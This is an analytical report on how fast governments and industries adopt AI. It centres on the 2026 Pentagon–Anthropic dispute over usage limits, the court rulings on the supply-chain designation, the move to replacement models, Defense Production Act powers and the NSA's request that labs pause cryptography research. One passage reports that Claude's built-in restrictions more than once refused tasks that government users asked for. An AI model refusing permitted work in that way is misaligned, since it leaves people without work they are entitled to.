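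By NGA's own figures, the gain is smaller across its whole workforce. Its analysts went through 40% more imagery in a year thanks to image recognition, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. That is a big improvement for an agency, but far less than the tenfold gain that the anonymous NGA official claimed for targeting. Analysts also have to write reports, check sources and answer questions from commanders, and software that finds objects in pictures doesn't speed up all those tasks equally.

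A technical agency can help a large force adopt AI by lending it people. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that NGA keeps 80 to 100 staff at a typical combatant command and up to 130 at the busiest, and that they can help a commander without asking headquarters for permission. The agency has also set up a 90-day process for vetting companies' image-recognition models, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

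Intelligence agencies probably look faster at putting AI to use than they are, because successes are more likely to become public than failures, as with the labs' announcements of new deployments. The Mythos tests also left the agencies with the slower job of fixing vulnerabilities in classified systems. Half a dozen engineers can help find the vulnerabilities, but the administrators of every affected system have to fix them.

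## What did the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic show?

On 27 February 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which was then the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. The next day President Trump announced air strikes on Iran, and Maven's users kept relying on Claude during the war. The break tested how dependent the military had become on one lab and how quickly it could switch to another.

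### What each side wanted

Anthropic already gave national security users looser terms than its ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). But they could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

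The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the lab's usage policy. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include this clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

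Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. He was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. For example, US agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine such data with other records to profile everyone in a city.

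The Pentagon's position was that the law and the government, not a supplier, should decide what the military does. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would hold a veto. Michael's objection was more practical. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, apparently the raid that captured Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the break that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

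Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case for the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable concern, since a commander who plans around a tool needs to know it will be available. But an "any lawful use" clause only partly addresses it, because a lab's training can also lead a model to refuse a task. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals judges noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

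### From ultimatum to removal

The dates below come from Lin's order, Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals ruling, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and demands agreement to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
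| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal designation |
| 5 or 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures before her court |
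| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the designation under a second law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Trump's post came 73 minutes before the deadline. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

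The Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Both actions make sense if the Pentagon mainly wanted different contract terms and could not yet do without the product, but they would be odd if it suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

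### Two laws, two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation is a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' work. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The definition in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader and includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review decisions under FASCSA, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

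Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic also didn't meet the law's definition of a risk. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But a deployed copy of Claude doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

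Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lawfare had also concluded in an early legal analysis that the designation went beyond the statute, though it accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability.

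In case No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the majority counted this as manipulation, even when done with "noble intentions". The lack of a remote kill switch did not help Anthropic's case, because the department needs new versions and cannot rely on models that never change. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. They held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic had later contested the designation and lost. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

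Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The word appears in the statute beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion. On her reading, the law doesn't apply to a contractor that openly sets limits and enforces them. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk designation.

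That warning is hard to dismiss because every lab decides during training what its model will refuse, so the majority's reasoning about new versions could apply to any of them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern about other suppliers doesn't depend on whether Anthropic was right about Claude.

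In practice, Claude remains barred from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. Neither case could have forced the Pentagon to put Claude back into Maven, because Lin left the department free to choose another vendor.

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. That pattern is suggestive, but three cases are a small sample.

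### How long did it take to change supplier?

Counting from 6 March, the 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael said the move was about 90% complete and should finish by the end of the month. It is unclear whether it did. At a constant rate since the order, the work would have finished around 1 October, close to his forecast. But the last few systems may have been the hardest, especially since Maven had moved months earlier. Michael also did not say what the 90% measured, which could be systems, users or the amount of work, and a single remaining system might matter more than dozens of small ones.

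Civilian agencies got rid of Claude far more quickly. On 27 February, the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office immediately blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week. This was probably because these agencies used Claude mainly as a chatbot, while the military had built it into other software. An agency that can give up a model so quickly probably didn't depend on it much, though some staff may have lost a tool they used every day.

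Even on a classified network, replacing the model itself is quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, explained that Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places. It had no direct connection to weapons. The data feeds, maps and user accounts could therefore stay where they were.

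The work built around the model takes longer to change. Suppose an intelligence unit uses written instructions to have Claude turn reports into a table, which another program loads onto a map. A new model might label the columns differently or leave a blank where Claude wrote "unknown". Someone has to find the fault, rewrite the instructions and test them again on old reports. Each office that built its own tools has to do this separately. The new model also needs security approval, and Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months.

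Users of a new model have to relearn which answers to doubt. An analyst who has used Claude for a year may know that it handles place names well but sometimes confuses dates. The new model may handle dates well but confuse place names, so the analyst could spend time checking the dates and miss a wrong village. Kahn worries that users will trust the new model too much in this early period, a tendency called automation bias. She expects the heaviest users to be the most affected, since they have the most elaborate workflows and know the old model's weaknesses best.

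Replacing Claude was quicker than adopting it. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance alone took 18 months, and 16 months passed between the announcement that Claude was available at IL6 and its known use in the Iran war. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other models in just over six months. By then it had the data connections and trained staff it had lacked at the start, and newer labs said the military had sped up their approvals. The comparison probably makes the department look slightly faster than it usually is, because a wartime order from the Secretary gets more attention than an ordinary software change.

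### Did users prefer the replacements?

Michael's claim that Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT models seems to conflict with earlier reporting. A Reuters story on KSL cited Pentagon staff, former officials and IT contractors who were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives.

Both reports may be accurate. Reuters spoke to people around the start of May, when many had little or no experience of a replacement on classified systems. Michael spoke four months later about newer versions of ChatGPT. If the Pentagon stopped installing new versions of Claude after March, as seems likely, his users were comparing a recent OpenAI model with an old Anthropic one. That comparison would be weak evidence of which lab was ahead in September, but it would show how quickly a model loses its appeal once updates stop.

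Neither report gives test results or the number of people its sources spoke for. Michael had written the memo that justified the change, and some of the contractors may have had to do the extra work. A better test would compare how long staff take to do the same task with each model and how many errors they make.

### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Its written limits looked similar to Anthropic's. The comparison below uses Lin's account for Anthropic and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) for OpenAI.

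| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons systems, and "human responsibility for the use of force" |
| Other uses | Most other restrictions dropped | No high-stakes automated systems that track behaviour |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, technical safeguards, cloud-only use and cleared OpenAI staff |

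OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and asked the Pentagon to offer these terms to every lab. One likely reason is that the two companies disagreed about who could override the limits. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic included some of the company's own wording, but that Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it judged this necessary.

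The wording on weapons also leaves room for interpretation. "Human responsibility" is close to existing Pentagon policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander could take responsibility for a weapon that chooses its own targets, so Altman's phrase alone does not rule out everything that Anthropic's ban did. The cloud-only rule may matter more in practice. It keeps OpenAI's models in data centres and off drones' onboard computers, so a drone can't rely on them if it must keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio link. The rule does not prevent the models from helping to run an automated system while the link works.

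In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work his company had lost, but Scientific American reported that OpenAI soon added surveillance guardrails to its terms after a backlash from staff and the public. This suggests that the original protection was weaker than the announcement implied.

Google's terms are less clear. A source told Reuters around the time of the May agreements that Google had signed a deal for classified use of its models. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, so Google probably accepted some version of it, but may also have negotiated limits, as OpenAI did.

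### How much power did each side have?

Anthropic had less immediate control over the military than people implied in the public argument. It could not turn Claude off, watch how soldiers used it or stop a particular operation. Its main power was to withhold the next version, and the strength of that power depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of other labs. If another lab can match the model within three months, a refusal delays the government by roughly three months plus the time needed to install the replacement and rebuild the work around it, and the old copy keeps working in the meantime.

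A lab has more power when it has something the government can't get elsewhere. On 17 April, six weeks after the removal order, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, which the NSA was reportedly using within days. Michael kept the supply-chain label in place but called Mythos a "separate national security moment". In effect, the government was willing to exclude Anthropic only where it thought it had substitutes.

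The government's power over Anthropic extended beyond its own purchases. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to another lab's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. These are the company's own figures from a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, but the government did not dispute that contractors had begun to reconsider relying on Claude.

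Even so, Anthropic did not sign. The government could hurt and replace the company, but it had not obtained the terms it wanted. The threat of replacement was credible largely because other labs were willing to supply the military. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours, and xAI had also reached one for classified systems. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers kept working with the Pentagon. If all the leading labs had insisted on the same two bans, Hegseth's position would have been much weaker.

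Michael called it a mistake to rely on one model, because its maker might also have fallen behind. That lesson would apply even without a dispute over ethics. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can replace a lab that refuses its terms and can also move to whichever lab takes the lead. This requires running more installations and doing more approvals and testing. Units would also have to avoid building their work so closely around one model that they can't easily switch, which may mean giving up some of the features that make the best model worth having.

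The designation could shorten or lengthen the conversion lag. By May the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, so the threat did not deter the largest suppliers, and it may have made some of them quicker to accept the Pentagon's terms. But technology trade associations told Lin that the measures had frozen partnerships and left contractors unsure what to do about products that already contained Claude's work. A contractor that fears another sudden ban has a reason to wait before building a new model into military software, or to spend months making sure it can remove the model later.

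## Can a government force the pace by law or in an emergency?

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, but within days the administration had apparently chosen the supply-chain risk designation instead, Lawfare reported. A designation can only remove a supplier, while an order under the Act might have let the Pentagon obtain a model on its own terms. The government could also take over a lab, place officials inside one or waive its own rules. These measures could get the government a new model sooner, but they would do much less to connect it to an office's records or teach staff to use it.

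### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct industry during the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes two powers in the Act, one much stronger than the other.

The government can put its own orders ahead of every other customer's, and it regularly does so, including for software. Under such an order, a lab would have to run the Pentagon's requests first when its servers were busy. For classified work, a priority order to a chip maker might help more than one to a lab, because the Pentagon is short of computing power. The chips would still need a secure building, power and staff with security clearances.

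The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president chooses. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since, so its limits are unclear. Some agencies think they can make a company supply something it doesn't normally sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. Regulations under the Act also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

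So a lot depends on whether the government is asking for a product that already exists. The assessments below are Rozenshtein's.

| Demand on the lab | Is it an existing product? | Government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government first | Yes | Well established |
| Supply the same model without contractual limits on its use | Disputed | Uncertain, but the Act's broad wording helps the government |
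| Retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions | Probably not | Weaker, and may conflict with the lab's free-speech rights |

If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that the model is the same with or without them. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without those limits. A lab that refused would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can do within days.

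An order for the weights would raise the same question. The leading US labs mostly sell access to their best models and keep the weights, though they install copies on classified networks. If the government won, it could keep running the model and, with enough skilled people, retrain it. But the labs would keep releasing better models every few months, and the government would need a new order for each one.

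An order also binds only the company, so its engineers can resign or do exactly what the order requires and no more. Steckler notes that employees resigned from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the companies voluntarily signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails Anthropic wanted. An engineer who knows why a model keeps failing on a certain kind of report could save a military unit weeks of work, but a court can't easily tell whether that engineer is trying to help.

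Using the Act this way might also weaken support for it. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" for a strong law, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That support matters because Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. Most of its powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, and a House bill would extend them by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration was still directing money under the Act in late October, but it doesn't show whether the administration could still compel a company to accept a contract.

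Rozenshtein suggests that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to make Anthropic give in. Anthropic didn't.

### Taking over a lab, or building a public one

The president would probably need a new law to take over a lab. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do it. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

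The Constitution would also require fair payment. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. That is more than a third of the US defence budget for 2026, which Steckler puts at roughly $1 trillion.

For that money the government would get everything the company owns, including the weights, unreleased models, training code and contracts for computing power. It would not get the staff, who could leave for a rival lab. Many of them aren't American citizens, so if the government required security clearances for the work, it would lose part of the team at once. Owning the lab also wouldn't change how officials work. An official who can't use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox would still be unable to.

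Some people want the government to lead the development of frontier AI from the start. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The commission proposed long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a top priority rating for their supplies, which would have made the government more like a very large customer than an owner. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the state to get more directly involved and the leading researchers to move to a secure site.

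A state-run project should be better protected against theft. The government would also have each model on the day its training finished, with no usage policy to negotiate.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They wrote that a project this large would be hard to hide, and that China might respond by sabotaging it or racing to match it.

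The government may also be no faster than the labs. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". Congress hadn't approved the money when Steckler wrote in August 2026, and he expects construction to take years even with waivers. Putting one office in charge doesn't guarantee speed. A single office has run the F-35 fighter program since 2001, and the program has still had over a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

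With a single project, the government would also lose the benefit of competition. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to other labs. If a state project fell behind or built something its users couldn't work with, the government might have no alternative.

The Manhattan Project is also a better comparison for hacking, which a few specialists can do, than for logistics, where thousands of offices would still have to change how they work.

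### Officials inside the labs, and a request to stop

The government could place officials inside the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The officials would see new models months before release, so agencies could plan tests and security reviews earlier. But they would mostly learn about the model themselves, and the people who need help using it are in the agencies. The Anthropic engineers at the NSA probably did more to shorten the lag than such officials would, because they brought their knowledge of the model to its users.

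The government already sees more of the labs' unreleased work than the public knew. The NSA examines unreleased models closely and occasionally slows them down, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It isn't clear why it keeps these reviews quiet.

In late 2026 there was an unusually clear example of the government learning something important from the labs. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre about faster-than-expected progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei writes that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could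 steal the work.

Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the NSA wanted the two companies to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, weeks after it was reportedly made. By the next day, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

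The government's public warnings were confusing. On 2 December the NSA called the labs' discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but a statement it issued with two other federal bodies that day found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

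In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

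They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they did not announce a pause. VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused.

The government had good reasons to ask rather than order. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies do work, not for stopping research. The government also depended on the labs to tell it what they had found, and a lab that expects an order after each disclosure has a reason to disclose less. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly linked the companies' cooperation to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six US companies signed on 29 September. Still, a request carries extra weight from a government that has blacklisted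 one of these companies and held back other models.

The labs could quickly pass on what they knew, since a mathematical weakness can be explained in a document. Protecting computers against it takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what the problem is, but they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography until the first half of 2027, which is still years earlier than they had planned. Government offices with older systems and fewer specialists will probably take longer.

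### Waiving the government's own rules

Waivers could shorten the lag because they act directly on government offices, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can already waive requirements that aren't in statute. The Pentagon has also abolished its slow formal process for deciding what equipment the military needs, and has given single executives control of whole groups of related programs. Steckler sees the case for both changes but warns that, without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build or offices what to buy.

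A waiver can save months of review, but it can't make people trust a system. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. Such doubts may become more common because the Pentagon ordered cuts in May 2025 of nearly 74% to its testing office's staff and 80% to the office's budget.

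A fast contract doesn't help much if testing goes badly. In 2012 the Navy quickly awarded a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that first flew a year later. The Pentagon didn't clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It can move this fast because the drones are cheap and soldiers stop using the ones that fail. A chatbot that drafts memos is as easy to abandon, so a long review is hard to justify. But a model that helps choose targets could do serious harm before anyone noticed a fault.

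### Replicator and LUCAS

A program can be slow even with strong political backing. Replicator was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months but delivered only hundreds, partly because it relied on the armed services' budgets and therefore on their contracts and choice of aircraft. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, had funded it this way to avoid creating "new bureaucracy".

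A weakened industrial base also limited output. The Switchblade, the program's main drone, was not ready for the jamming in Ukraine because early testing had been limited. Replicator came with no changes to doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them.

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, did much better. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. In summer 2025 it won a $30 million contract through a fast purchasing program the Pentagon set up in 2022. Less than a year later, the drone was flying in combat in the war with Iran.

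Steckler takes this as a reason to buy from more small, specialised companies, but other differences probably mattered too. SpektreWorks based the drone on Iran's Shahed, a basic design already proven by large-scale use in Ukraine and the Middle East. LUCAS was one product from one company, while Replicator had to satisfy several services with different preferences. The war also gave commanders an immediate use for the drone.

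The comparison is somewhat unfair to Replicator, because getting one type of drone into combat is easier than delivering thousands of systems. It is still unclear how many drones SpektreWorks can make.

Among AI projects, adding Claude to Maven looks most like LUCAS, since few people had to change jobs or give up equipment. Support from senior leaders seems to help most when it reduces the number of offices that can block a project. The way Hicks funded Replicator gave the services more chances to block it.

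### What a major war would change

Steckler expects a total war to lower most barriers to military AI. Political resistance would be among the first to go, and purchasing would speed up as it went. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, for example, the US government set up the War Production Board and gave it sweeping authority over industry. Commanders might still hold on to familiar equipment at first, as in Ukraine, where senior leaders resisted small attack drones until the needs of soldiers at the front forced them to give way.

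Smaller wars don't reliably have this effect. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand mines, but deliveries took years, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delay.

Even a total war wouldn't quickly solve the industrial problems. The United States relies on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and many of the simpler chips that drones need, and it can't replace those suppliers by decree. Training takes time too. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first didn't arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently.

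Frontier models would avoid some of these problems, since software is easy to copy and needs no batteries. But they depend on advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply just as the military needed more chips. The government could take capacity from commercial data centres, but it would have to secure them before using them for secret work.

Haste also has drawbacks. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and more were lost to engine problems than to enemy fire.

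Steckler worries most that the changes would come too late. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. If the next war starts suddenly, the military will have to fight mostly with what it has already built, tested and trained on. To use large numbers of autonomous drones well, the military would have to rewrite doctrine and reorganise units and supply chains, and a short war might end before it could do either.

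### Does slow adoption lead to a rush?

If a crisis is a bad time to start using AI, agencies might be safer adopting it steadily beforehand. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, makes this argument about the US government:

1. The government is behind the private sector because it has too few technical staff, outdated IT and little reward for trying new things. These problems will persist.
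2. Faster AI progress turns the same delay into a larger gap in capability.
3. The pressure to catch up grows until a conspicuous failure, or a change in the administration's priorities, sets off a rush in which agencies cut corners on testing and security.
4. A late rush is more dangerous than an early one, because the models will be more powerful and there may be fewer suppliers, which gives the government less bargaining power.

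Vaintrob therefore wants agencies to start now, but with safeguards simple enough to keep working in a crisis. In case agencies don't do this, people outside government should prepare emergency teams of AI experts who could join them at short notice. These teams would supply some of the working knowledge that a legal order can't.

Vaintrob gives little direct evidence that gradual adoption is safer, though the claim is plausible, since an agency with two years' practice should know more about what can go wrong. It also isn't obvious that a crisis would lead agencies to use more AI. If an AI system had caused the crisis, they might well use less. The argument works better for a crisis such as a foreign hack that exposed how weak the government's old systems were.

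Early adoption could also make the government less willing to regulate AI, because restrictions would disrupt its own work. Vaintrob accepts that steady adoption might make officials too comfortable with the risks, but thinks a government without its own experts is more vulnerable to influence from AI companies. Some critics of faster adoption reply that better-equipped agencies won't produce better rules if politicians don't want any.

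The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Pentagon, a heavy user of AI, tried to remove a lab's safety limits. But the NSA, which was using Mythos before the public could, has been willing to slow down unreleased models.

No disaster prompted the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI, which has included the 2025 cuts in testing and Hegseth's 30-day target. This fits Vaintrob's warning that a change in political priorities can be enough to start one. It also suggests that years of careful adoption are only a partial remedy, because a single memo can still remove an agency's testers.

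## How fast do the industries a state depends on take up AI?

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil within 54 days of the order, but no US official can give a shipyard or an engine maker a similar order. The government can buy from companies, fund their research, set the rules they work under and open its laboratories to them. It can use the Defense Production Act to have its purchases filled before other customers'. But a company's managers decide whether to reorganise its work around AI, even in an industry essential to the military. China's government goes further and sets adoption targets for industry.

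Unlike ministries, companies can lose customers if they are slow to adopt AI. Schneider and Mittelsteadt expected this pressure to do more than anything else to spread AI through the US economy, though they warned that established firms would try to slow the change. The pressure is probably weakest in arms production, which has few sellers and one main buyer. Steckler writes that the big defence contractors have long blocked or bought up their competitors, and that newer companies such as Anduril have started buying smaller ones too. These contractors may also wait to adopt AI because they fear another ban like the one on Claude.

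The government can speed up adoption by changing its own rules. Schneider and Mittelsteadt give the example of a Food and Drug Administration proposal to approve organisations that make medical software, instead of reviewing each product. A company could then update an AI tool without a new review each time. The need for repeated reviews is much the same problem that the Pentagon has with authorizations to operate.

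### What the adoption figures measure

About 25% of US business establishments use AI, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026). The survey asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks (NC Department of Commerce, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). A restaurant whose owner asked a chatbot to rewrite the menu therefore counts the same as a factory that has redesigned its production line around AI.

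A corner shop also counts as much as a large manufacturer in the headline figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is probably a better guide to the large companies that a state relies on. But in the North Carolina analysis, manufacturing ranks in the lower half of industries for AI use.

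Businesses are adopting AI faster than they expected. The 25% is 2.3 percentage points above what they had predicted six months earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a lower range of 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. The bureau's older figures aren't comparable because its question used to cover only AI used to produce goods or services. Broadening the question roughly doubled the measured rate, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026).

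The consultancy McKinsey gets a much higher figure. In its 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. But Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, and that 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. We can learn little from it about the typical American business, which is small.

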